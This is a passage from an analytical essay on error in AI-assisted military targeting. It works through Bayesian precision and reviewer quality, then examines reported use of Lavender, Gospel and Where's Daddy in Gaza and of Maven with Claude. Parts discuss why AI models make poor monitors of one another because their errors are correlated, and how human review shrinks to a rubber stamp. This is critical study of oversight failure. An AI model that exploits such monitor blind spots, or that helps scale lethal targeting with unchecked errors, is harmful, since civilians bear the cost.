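Both reviewers let the army hit the same 6,840 combatants, but the weak reviewer also approves 6,930 more strikes than the other does that hit somebody else or nobody. He may feel that he is working hard because he rejects 1,980 wrong names, but this raises precision by only about four percentage points. Experiments are needed to show how close real reviewers come to either figure.

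With the strong reviewer, location becomes the larger problem. Wrong identifications account for 990 of the failed strikes, while 1,710 fail because a real combatant is not at the place attacked. (The example assumes that the wrong place never happens to contain another combatant.) A better classifier would therefore address only the smaller source of error. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed, the vast majority caused by human error. In some cases people missed signs that civilians were present, and in others they mistook civilians for combatants, often because they had linked intelligence to the wrong place or person.

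The base rate matters as much as the quality of the model. If the same army searches a district with only 1,000 combatants among the million, the same model finds 900 of them and wrongly marks 9,990 other people, so precision falls to 8.3%. A model that worked tolerably in a military camp can therefore be useless in a city, where combatants are a much smaller share of the population.

### The rule behind the figures

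Odds make the calculation easier to follow. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one combatant for every 99 other people, which is the same as a 1% chance. Each stage then has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it passes a combatant divided by how often it passes anyone else. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the model × likelihood ratio of the reviewer

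The model passes 90% of combatants and 1% of others, so the ratio of its pass rates is 90. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/99 by 90 gives odds of 0.91, equivalent to the 47.6% in the example. The weak reviewer passes 95% of combatants and 80% of others, a ratio of about 1.19, which raises the odds to 1.08. The strong reviewer's ratio of 9.5 raises them to 8.64 instead, or 89.6%. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A reviewer with a ratio below 1 would lower the share of combatants on the list.

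Location is a further condition for the strike to succeed, not evidence about whether someone is a combatant, so the army has to multiply the probability by 0.8. Conditions like this make errors grow. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the general formula: if all m steps of a process must succeed, and each does so independently with probability a, the process succeeds with probability a to the power m. At 99% per step, a ten-step process succeeds 90.4% of the time and a hundred-step process 36.6% of the time.

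The rule for odds assumes that the errors are conditionally independent. Among non-combatants, the model's mistake about someone must not make the reviewer more likely to be wrong about that person, and the same must hold among combatants. Without this assumption, the army can't take the reviewer's ratio from a test on randomly chosen people and has to measure it on people the model has already marked.

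Shared errors make a system more reliable when all its parts must be right, but less reliable when one part checks another. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a system that combines the answers of several parts and needs all of them to be right. If each part fails on 10% of problems and they all fail on the same 10%, the whole is still right 90% of the time, which is the best result possible. If there were two parts and their failures never overlapped, it would be right only 80% of the time. Overlap is the worst case for a reviewer who is meant to catch the model's mistakes, because he approves the people the model wrongly selected.

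### When the reviewer reads the same data

Suppose the reviewer was rated strong because he rejected about 90% of randomly chosen civilians in a test. He now reads the same phone records as the model. Of the 9,900 people the model wrongly marked, 7,920 are traders, drivers and reporters whose records resemble a combatant's. The same pattern misleads him, so he approves them all. He rejects 90% of the remaining 1,980 and wrongly approves the other 198.

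The list now contains 8,550 combatants and 8,118 others, so precision is 51.3%. The strong reviewer has done slightly worse than the weak one. His earlier test was unlikely to reveal this, because those 7,920 people are only 0.8% of the civilians in the population and a random sample would contain very few of them. They are all among the cases he reviews because the model selected them.

Whether automated reviewers would do better depends on how different their mistakes are. The evidence for language models is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for the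 agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models and models built for making decisions as graders of written work. The two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places, and the pattern recurred with a decision model from a second vendor. The study can't establish whether the overlap comes from shared training, unstated marking conventions or other causes, and it tested only two decision models.

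An army could instead discount votes that are likely to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement among judges with correlated mistakes, but finds that no single fixed rule works best in every setting it tested. All these experiments used text, and a model that detects vehicles in drone images may behave differently. Still, an army should have to measure how often three models make mistakes together before it lists their agreement as three pieces of evidence.

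### What later processing cannot restore

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on what any later stage can do. In words, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about the world. In symbols, let X be the fact of interest, such as whether a man is a combatant. Let Y be the data collected about him and let Z be anything computed from Y, such as a score or a summary. If Z depends on X only through Y, so that X → Y → Z, then:

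I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if the processing preserves everything in the data that is relevant to the question. A model can make phone records far more useful to an analyst by sorting and summarising them. But if a reporter and a courier leave the same trace in the records, no model or reviewer can tell them apart using those records alone.

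Reviewers can still be useful under the theorem. A reviewer who sees only the score can't do better than the score allows, but one who returns to the records may recover what the model discarded, for example by listening to an intercepted call after reading a doubtful summary of it. A reviewer also knows things that were never in the data. Someone who recognised Zaidan's voice from television would have had a new source of information.

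A new source W can raise the total, and information theory gives the exact amount:

I(X; Y, W) = I(X; Y) + I(X; W | Y)

The last term measures what W adds once Y is known. It is zero if W only repeats what Y contains, as when two agencies pass on the same informant's claim under different report numbers. The circular check of the Belgrade coordinates failed for this reason, and a few more hours of drone video in Kabul would probably have added little.

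Software can also supply the new source. Devitt and colleagues propose a shared network through which hospitals and aid organisations could report protected places to armed forces, with AI helping to detect such places and catch human mistakes. An automatic comparison with the no-strike list might have caught the match that headquarters missed in Kunduz. In the worked example, such software would count as a strong reviewer using different data.

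### Data that ages and labels that harden

In practice, inputs deteriorate between collection and the strike, though the million-person example assumes they do not. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, working in fields such as health and conservation. They define data cascades as compounding events in which problems with data cause harm further down the line. These cascades had a prevalence of 92% in the study and were hard to see, slow to appear and often avoidable. They also found that data is the most undervalued part of AI work, much as Tenet had said of target databases.

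How long an error lasts depends on how often new data replaces the old. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this for self-driving cars. Each error in one module raises the rate of errors in the next by α·exp(−β·t), where α is the strength of the immediate effect, t is the time since the error, and β is the speed at which the effect fades. The model assumes, plausibly, that the effect fades in a car because the cameras keep delivering new images. In a target database, where the Chinese embassy's old address lasted for three years, β can be close to zero because a wrong entry keeps its full effect until somebody corrects it.

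The 80% figure for location can hide this kind of decay. Suppose the army starts with a perfect list of addresses, 5% of the people on it move each week, and nobody updates it. After four weeks 81% of the addresses are right, and after twelve weeks 54%. The model's score and the reviewer's confidence would stay the same throughout.

A file also loses information about uncertainty as it moves along the chain. If the classifier's threshold is 0.80, a man who scores 0.81 and a man who scores 0.99 both enter the next stage as "yes". Suppose, generously, that 0.81 is the true probability that the first man is classified correctly. If there is also an 80% chance that the phone is his and a 90% chance that he still lives at the address, and these chances are independent, the probability that all three claims hold is 58%. A commander who reads the claims as three plain statements has no way to work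 out that figure. TechRaptor reports a related objection to SKYNET from Ball, that classification is inherently probabilistic and the evidence against people with scores near the threshold falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Writing the probabilities into the file would help if somebody had calibrated them, by checking that about 81% of the people who score 0.81 are combatants, and if each later stage carried them forward. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) found no earlier work that estimated how uncertainty accumulates when several AI components form an automated chain. They wrote a simulator to estimate it and tried it on two case studies. They studied software security, mainly in aviation, but the chain that produces a targeting file has the same structure.

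### Lower thresholds and recycled targets

Suppose the army's commanders want more targets, so the developers lower the threshold. The model now marks 95% of the combatants and 3% of everyone else. It finds 9,500 combatants instead of 9,000 but wrongly marks 29,700 people instead of 9,900, so precision falls from 47.6% to 24.2%.

The additional names are less reliable than the average for the whole list. Lowering the threshold has added 500 combatants and 19,800 other people, so only about one new name in 41 belongs to a combatant. The number of files to review has grown from 18,900 to 39,200. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less than half as much time for each file as before, and a larger share of the files is wrong. A developer can make this change by editing one number, so whoever is accountable for the target list ought to control that number and keep a record of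 every change to it.

A higher threshold has the reverse effect. If the model marked only half of the combatants and 0.1% of the others, precision would be 83.5%, but the model would miss 5,000 combatants. The right setting depends on the use. A long list with many mistakes may be acceptable for deciding whose phone to watch next, which may have been all that the SKYNET analysts wanted, but it would be indefensible as a list of people to kill.

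Strikes that nobody investigates, like the one on the shed, can corrupt the training data. With the weak reviewer, the army attacks 16,470 people as combatants, of whom 7,920 are not. If staff record all 16,470 as confirmed combatants, 48% of the new training examples are wrong, but the original list would have a precision of 100% according to the army's files. The next model learns from these examples to classify people like traders and reporters as combatants. When developers test it against the same records, it will seem to have improved, because they list the previous model's mistakes as correct answers.

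SKYNET had the beginnings of such a loop, because its training examples came from intelligence reports and its measure of success was based on whom the agency was already watching. In the second deck, analysts were told to look for common contacts and meeting places, then repeat the search with the people they found. This can uncover a real network, but it can also spread one mistaken suspicion to a man's friends. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) discusses data cascades alongside model-generated labels, and cites earlier research in which models got worse after repeated training on their own output. The remedy is to label a past target only after someone has confirmed the target's identity with evidence the model never used.

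### Why testing each part does not test the chain

Multiplying the accuracies of a chain's parts can be a poor way to estimate how the whole chain will perform, even if the supplier has tested the classifier and the army has tested its analysts and location software. *Atlas* (2026) tried this method on three workflows in which language models answer questions using retrieved documents. It ranked different configurations by the product of their parts' accuracies and compared this ranking with measured performance. The rank correlations were 0.30, 0.19 and 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and the most complicated workflow had the lowest.

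The product can be far too high. In *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a system that assigned parts of a task to different models would have succeeded 77.5% of the time if errors were independent, but it succeeded only 25% of the time. A system that used only the most capable models came closer to its predicted rate, succeeding 27.8% of the time against a predicted 43.1%. These numbers come from a small pilot with an acknowledged confound, so they are better evidence of the direction of the prediction error than of its size.

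Assuming that errors are independent can also be too pessimistic. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests how well models can work out how a program's running time grows when several pieces of code feed into one another, so that a mistake about an early piece gives every later piece the wrong input size. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 68.8% of the time with one piece and 35% with ten. If each piece had added an independent 31.2% chance of failure, it would have been right only about 2% of the time with ten. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% with one piece to 3.8% with two, mostly because it ran out of time. The single-piece scores were not enough to predict either result.

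A system can fail even when each of its parts works correctly. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incident reports from open-source projects and companies that combine several AI components, and they describe such cases among the failures at the boundaries between components. One possible cause, identified in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, is an invalid rule for combining the parts, which gives wrong answers even if every part is perfect. In the shed example, the invalid rule would be that trucks and pipes together mean a weapons store.

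Testing the chain therefore means putting known cases in at the start and following them to the end. *SETA* (2026) does this for systems made of several vision models. It disturbs the inputs slightly and traces how the resulting errors spread, to locate the component responsible. Paul and Nandy also introduced faults deliberately and report that automatic checks on output quality caught 73% of the gradual, silent failures before they reached users. That is encouraging, but about a quarter got through under controlled conditions.

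An army could run a similar test by inserting outdated addresses, mismatched phones and the records of known civilians, and counting how many reach the commander as approved targets. Reviewers should not know which files are tests. The hard part is finding enough people whose true status the army knows from an independent source; the SKYNET analysts, for example, had seven known couriers.

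## Gaza: Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

The SKYNET slides describe a model in detail but do not connect its scores to any strike. By contrast, Israeli intelligence officers have described bombing people's homes in Gaza using lists that software produced, but the military has not published the models, their test results or the target files.

The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. According to the officers, Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, Where's Daddy sent an alert when a marked person came home, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings to attack. The military says its software only helps analysts, who identify every target themselves.

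### The witnesses

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reports what six intelligence officers told him about generating targets with AI during the war. He identifies them by initials at most. He published the report in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run (+972 Magazine, 2024), and on its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The Guardian also ran the story, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports count as one source.

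*‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier +972 Magazine investigation, covered Gospel in November 2023. Common Dreams reports that it drew on seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials, along with official statements, data and interviews with Palestinians. Readers can't tell whether any of the seven were also among the six.

The officers had good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity means outsiders can't check what each of them was in a position to see. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst for RUSI, a British defence think tank, writes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The analyst had argued after the first reports that Gospel's role was limited, but found that the Lavender reports challenged that view. Other evidence supports parts of the story. Human Rights Watch (2024) compared the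 press reports with a lecture and a book by Israeli officers, and with data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

### How Lavender scored people

The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost all of them a rating from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch says some of the data behind the military's tools dates from before the war. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, also describes facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza that reportedly gathers biometric data without people's knowledge or consent, though nobody has shown that these images reached Lavender.

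The best public description of the method comes from Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In a 2021 book published under his initials, he explained how to build a "target machine" that scores people on hundreds or thousands of features. His examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People would choose the features at first, and the software would later identify others. Sariel wanted humans to keep the decision to attack, but he called them a bottleneck because they could not produce enough targets per day.

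He does not name Lavender, and his book about how to build such a machine doesn't prove that the military built Lavender that way. But his examples suggest how such a model could go wrong in Gaza. Frequent changes of phone and address might distinguish a militant in peacetime, but after a few weeks of bombing and evacuation orders they would be common to a large part of the population.

In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology, and identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the model a group of people they believe to be militants and a much larger unlabelled group, which includes both civilians and unidentified militants. The model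 finds features that are common in the first group and unusual in the second, then ranks everyone by how closely they resemble the first group.

Human Rights Watch says that this technique relies largely on guesswork when the population is large and most of the data is unconfirmed. That may be too harsh, because the technique suits problems where confirmed negative examples are scarce. But developers who have no confirmed civilians in their data can't get the number they need most, which is how many civilians the model wrongly marks.

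The training labels may have been wrong too. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely, including civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. No document or second witness has confirmed this. If this is true, the model learned to treat the phone habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy, and would have done so however well the developers built it.

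Other officers said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. A better classifier might have avoided marking the relatives. The errors involving shared names and second-hand phones occurred during aggregation, which combined data about two people into the single record that the model scored.

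### A sample of several hundred names

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right in 90% of cases. The army then approved Lavender for wide use against suspected junior militants, and officers had to treat its output more or less as an order, without examining the raw intelligence behind it.

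The 10% error rate comes from a sample that staff drew from people already marked, so it means that one marked person in ten was marked wrongly. A model that wrongly marked 10% of all civilians would be much worse. The sample was also large enough to give a useful estimate. With 300 names, for example, ordinary sampling error would put the true accuracy between about 87% and 93%.

It is less clear what the staff counted as a correct identification. Abraham first says they checked for affiliation with Hamas, but later describes the 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. If staff accepted any affiliation, the share of marked people who were not fighters was higher than 10%. The officers also don't say what evidence the staff used. If staff relied on the same phone records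 as the model, they would have made some of the same mistakes.

B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at officers to bring more. The Unit 8200 officer had also said in the 2023 lecture that staff ranked the results and set the threshold. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, and when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list filled with police and civil defence workers.

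An error rate of ten per cent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors, but only if the sample came from a list of the same length and quality. If the threshold fell after the check, the true number was probably higher, and nobody has reported a second check.

Four of the six officers gave the figure of about 37,000, and the military denies that such a kill list existed. The claim has also changed in retelling, from Abraham's "as many as" 37,000 people marked to the Lieber Institute's "at least" 37,000 recommendations within six weeks. Neither figure counts people attacked.

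B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because several officers described a mood of revenge after 7 October, and an angry, unconstrained analyst might well have been wrong more than one time in ten. To test it, the army would have to compare Lavender with analysts who judged the same people under the same pressure, and no such comparison is public.

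### Twenty seconds per person

The officers said they were required to check only that a suspected junior militant was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and described himself as a stamp of approval. He mentioned how quickly one can tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests he was listening to calls.

This check would catch a militant's phone that had gone to his wife, but not one that had gone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which B. called the most common case. Among men, the check passed militants and civilians alike, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

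A shortage of time does not fully explain the 20-second checks. B. said he handled dozens of names a day, and checking 50 names at that speed takes about 17 minutes, though he may have had a great deal of other work. The army had also decided how much effort to spend on each kind of target. Another officer defended that decision, saying that a senior commander deserved an analyst's time and a junior militant did not. This officer accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person as a result.

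The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and, in Abraham's account, from a single officer, B., describing his own work. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributes it to "intelligence officers". Others among the six described similarly cursory checks, so B. was probably not unusual, but it is not known how many reviews were this short.

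### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel is better documented because the military itself has written about it. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until January 2023, said that its AI-assisted targets division produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year before then. In a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the military said that Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" and gives a recommendation to a researcher. The goal was for the recommendation to match a person's identification completely.

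Such agreement is good evidence only if the person works independently, and a unit that aims for complete agreement could start to see disagreement as a fault.

Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably learns in the same way as Lavender, though it found less information about how Gospel works. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, identified a related weakness after the 2021 war. Gospel had data on what was a target but lacked the negative examples a developer would want, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected.

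According to press reports summarised by Human Rights Watch, Gospel's lists covered military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts described power targets as civilian structures that the army attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. If that account is true, the main failure was the human decision to attack these structures. Software that picked out a tower block for this purpose would be working as intended, and making it more accurate would only help the army find more such targets.

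### From a name to a bombed house

Before this war, the officers said, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy checks of who they were and where they lived. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. Analysts could not do the old checks for tens of thousands of people, so the new policy created the demand for Lavender.

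The military also needed addresses for the people it marked. Surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, and Where's Daddy, one of several tracking programs, notified a targeting officer when a marked person entered their family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. The organization also considers phone location data too imprecise on its own to establish that a particular person is in a particular building.

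Fairly junior people could start this process. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This had seemed sensible to him at the time, but in retrospect he saw it as a serious decision. He said nobody at a high level made such decisions.

The army then chose a bomb. Three officers said that it used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save the expensive ones. It therefore spared suspects who lived in high-rise buildings but could destroy a smaller house with everyone inside. In December 2023 CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45% of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided. The estimate supports the claim that such bombs were common but doesn't show whom they were used against. The military responded that it chooses munitions on operational and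 humanitarian grounds, and that a clear majority of those it uses are precision-guided.

Software also estimated how many civilians were in the house. The officers said that it took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the share of people who had left the neighbourhood:

expected civilians = registered residents × (1 − share evacuated)

If half of the neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house with ten registered residents as holding five people. This may be reasonable as an average, but people don't spread themselves evenly among houses. If the 50 people remaining from ten such houses crowded into two of them, with 25 in each, the software would still assign five people to every house. An officer allowed to risk 15 deaths could then approve a strike on any of the ten, including the two where everyone was sheltering. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing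 that several families were hiding there.

Data that the military published by mistake provides some documentary evidence for this part. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, movements and running total of attacks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, but it resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation through more than a million phones. Such tracking is less accurate when phones have no power, and Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity. An officer might conclude that a block was nearly empty when its residents could not charge their phones.

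The officers said that in the first weeks they could kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. B. said the limit fell to five for a time, which made attacks difficult whenever a whole family was home, and then rose again. For strikes on some senior commanders, it exceeded 100. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* later gave this account strong support, describing an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, commanders could sometimes risk five and rarely ten or more.

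An officer with permission to risk 20 deaths can still refuse to risk them for an unimportant target, so the order alone does not show whether anyone weighed each case. Abraham's sources said the number applied to all junior suspects without such weighing. The military denies this.

Finally, the target might leave before the bomb fell. In one case an officer described, the alert came at 8 p.m. and the strike at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had seen a home struck when the intended target wasn't there, because nobody had checked again. A second check just before the strike would have taken little effort compared with the earlier steps, and sources said the army sometimes made one.

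Accounts differ on how long this lasted. In the full article, which Green Social Thought reposted, an officer called E. says the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Other sources date the approval for Lavender's wide use to about two weeks into the war, and one says tens of thousands of names entered the tracking system some weeks later. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates. Nobody can work out how many strikes began with Lavender until someone publishes dated orders.

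### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives its fullest answer in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), a page it has since revised. It rejects as completely false the claims that AI systems select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that staff regularly update and verify the data, and that being listed is not enough to identify someone as a target. It says Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine. The analyst must independently test each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to attack,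 after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that particular strike, because the rules do not permit approval by category. The IDF also argues that its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error. In a statement to The Washington Post, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage".

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts partly consistent. In both, software combines intelligence about people in Gaza, and a human approves the attack. The IDF says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives. The officers would agree, but they complain that the army bombed people on it anyway.

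Much of the reply also concerns what the rules require, while the officers describe what their units did during a few weeks under a special approval. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders had relaxed the rules or staff had ignored them. The military could help settle the matter by publishing how often analysts rejected a name. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, and an analyst examined each case independently, that rate should be about a tenth.

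The Washington Times (2024) reported that in April 2024 the military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation fourteen months earlier, in which the head of AI at the military's own intelligence unit showed software that rated people on that question. The military may have stopped using the tool, or it may describe a rating as something other than a prediction, but it has not said publicly which.

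### Cloud suppliers and Microsoft's decision

An intelligence unit may not have enough capacity in its own buildings to store a population's communications. Citing an earlier report, *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) lists IBM, Amazon, Google, Palantir, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Pegasus as suppliers whose services facilitate Israel's actions in Gaza. Pegasus is a spyware product, not a company. The list does not show that any of them built or hosted Lavender. Google and Amazon, for example, jointly supply cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract too broad to reveal much about a particular strike.

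In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Their sources said that intelligence staff had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it opened another review after the August reports.

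In September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued. Smith said the company acted because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. That rule concerns collection, the first stage of the pipeline, and Smith made no finding about who had died as a result of the surveillance.

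Microsoft based its decision on its own business records and did not read the customer's files. It could see how much storage the unit used but not which call had led to which target. A supplier in that position can withdraw a service when journalists or its own staff raise concerns, but it can't audit the strikes. The unit could also move its archive to another provider, so the decision may have changed where the recordings were kept more than how the military used them.

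### Investigations and missing records

Microsoft's review is the clearest case of anyone facing consequences over part of this pipeline. By early October 2026, no prosecution, court martial or disciplinary case over the training, approval or use of Lavender, Gospel or Where's Daddy had become public. Human Rights Watch notified Israel's Privacy Protection Authority about the data the military had put online, but the notification concerned a possible privacy breach, not the strikes.

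In April 2024 the Israeli military dismissed two officers after its strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. It blamed a mistaken identification and breaches of procedure, and did not attribute the error to Lavender. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over allegations including starvation as a method of warfare and attacks on civilians. The court did not mention targeting software in its public summary of the warrants.

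Anyone investigating the pipeline now would lack important records. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after such a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on to the next name, often without knowing whether the target had died.

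## Maven: how the American system works and what its suppliers answer for

American officials have talked far more openly about Maven than Israel's military has about Lavender. They have praised Maven at conferences and in interviews, and one described its use against Iran in a sworn declaration. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the system does and how fast it works, but much less about how often it is wrong.

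### From drone video to every command

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the project aimed to use computer vision to sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) credits the idea to a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, who ran Central Command (CENTCOM) at the time, says the military needed Maven because it was collecting huge amounts of information and did not have enough analysts to look at it.

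The detectors reached the field within a year. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that American forces were using them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017, a date it takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018. Palantir then supplied the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the detectors' output next to other intelligence. People call both the detectors and the platform "Maven", which causes confusion when somebody asks whether Maven chose a target.

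XVIII Airborne Corps, an army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, first tried the Maven platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. That year the United States also gave Ukraine a basic version for identifying Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the results as mixed and quotes an American commander who called the war "our laboratory".

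In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to open Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, counted 20,000 active users that year, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. The Marine Corps used to limit access to selected units on a classified network but has opened the system to all its commands, including the reserve, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme, and Il Foglio puts its allocation for 2027 at $2.3 billion.

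The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026. Separate systems sometimes disagree about a building, and an analyst who notices may go and check. If everyone works from one record, a mistake in it reaches them all, and nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### From data feed to strike order

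Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's workflow at a Palantir conference in March 2026. In Klare's account, Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources. Object detectors mark possible vehicles and enemy personnel in the imagery. The platform then combines everything on one map, which the military calls a common operating picture.

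A commander can select a target from the map. Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and suggests courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The commander picks one by clicking on the screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that systems of this kind can write the order in the correct format and send it to the unit, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. This removes a source of error, but it also removes a person who might have questioned the coordinates. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

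In the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, staff validate a target before they match a weapon to it. Stanley's description goes straight from identifying the target to a course of action. He was giving a short talk to Palantir's customers, and staff may validate targets elsewhere or in another part of the software, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone skips validation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot.

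Users of these systems can design their own displays and reorder the steps, which is useful in a headquarters where every job is different. But two officers who approved the same target may have looked at quite different screens, and an investigator can't tell from the target file alone what either of them saw unless the system saved it.

### What the language model did

Maven's language model for most of this period was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Reports differ on how close it came to choosing targets.

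Klare writes that Palantir's platform and Claude were combined in late 2024, and that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the military uses Claude through Maven to make targeting decisions. The BBC's sources, as relayed by TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, were more cautious. They said that Claude and other language models helped to identify potential targets from data that analysts had reviewed, and to prepare one-page reports for superiors. They valued Claude mainly for organizing huge amounts of information. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, describes targeting as a process and not a choice left to the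 machine.

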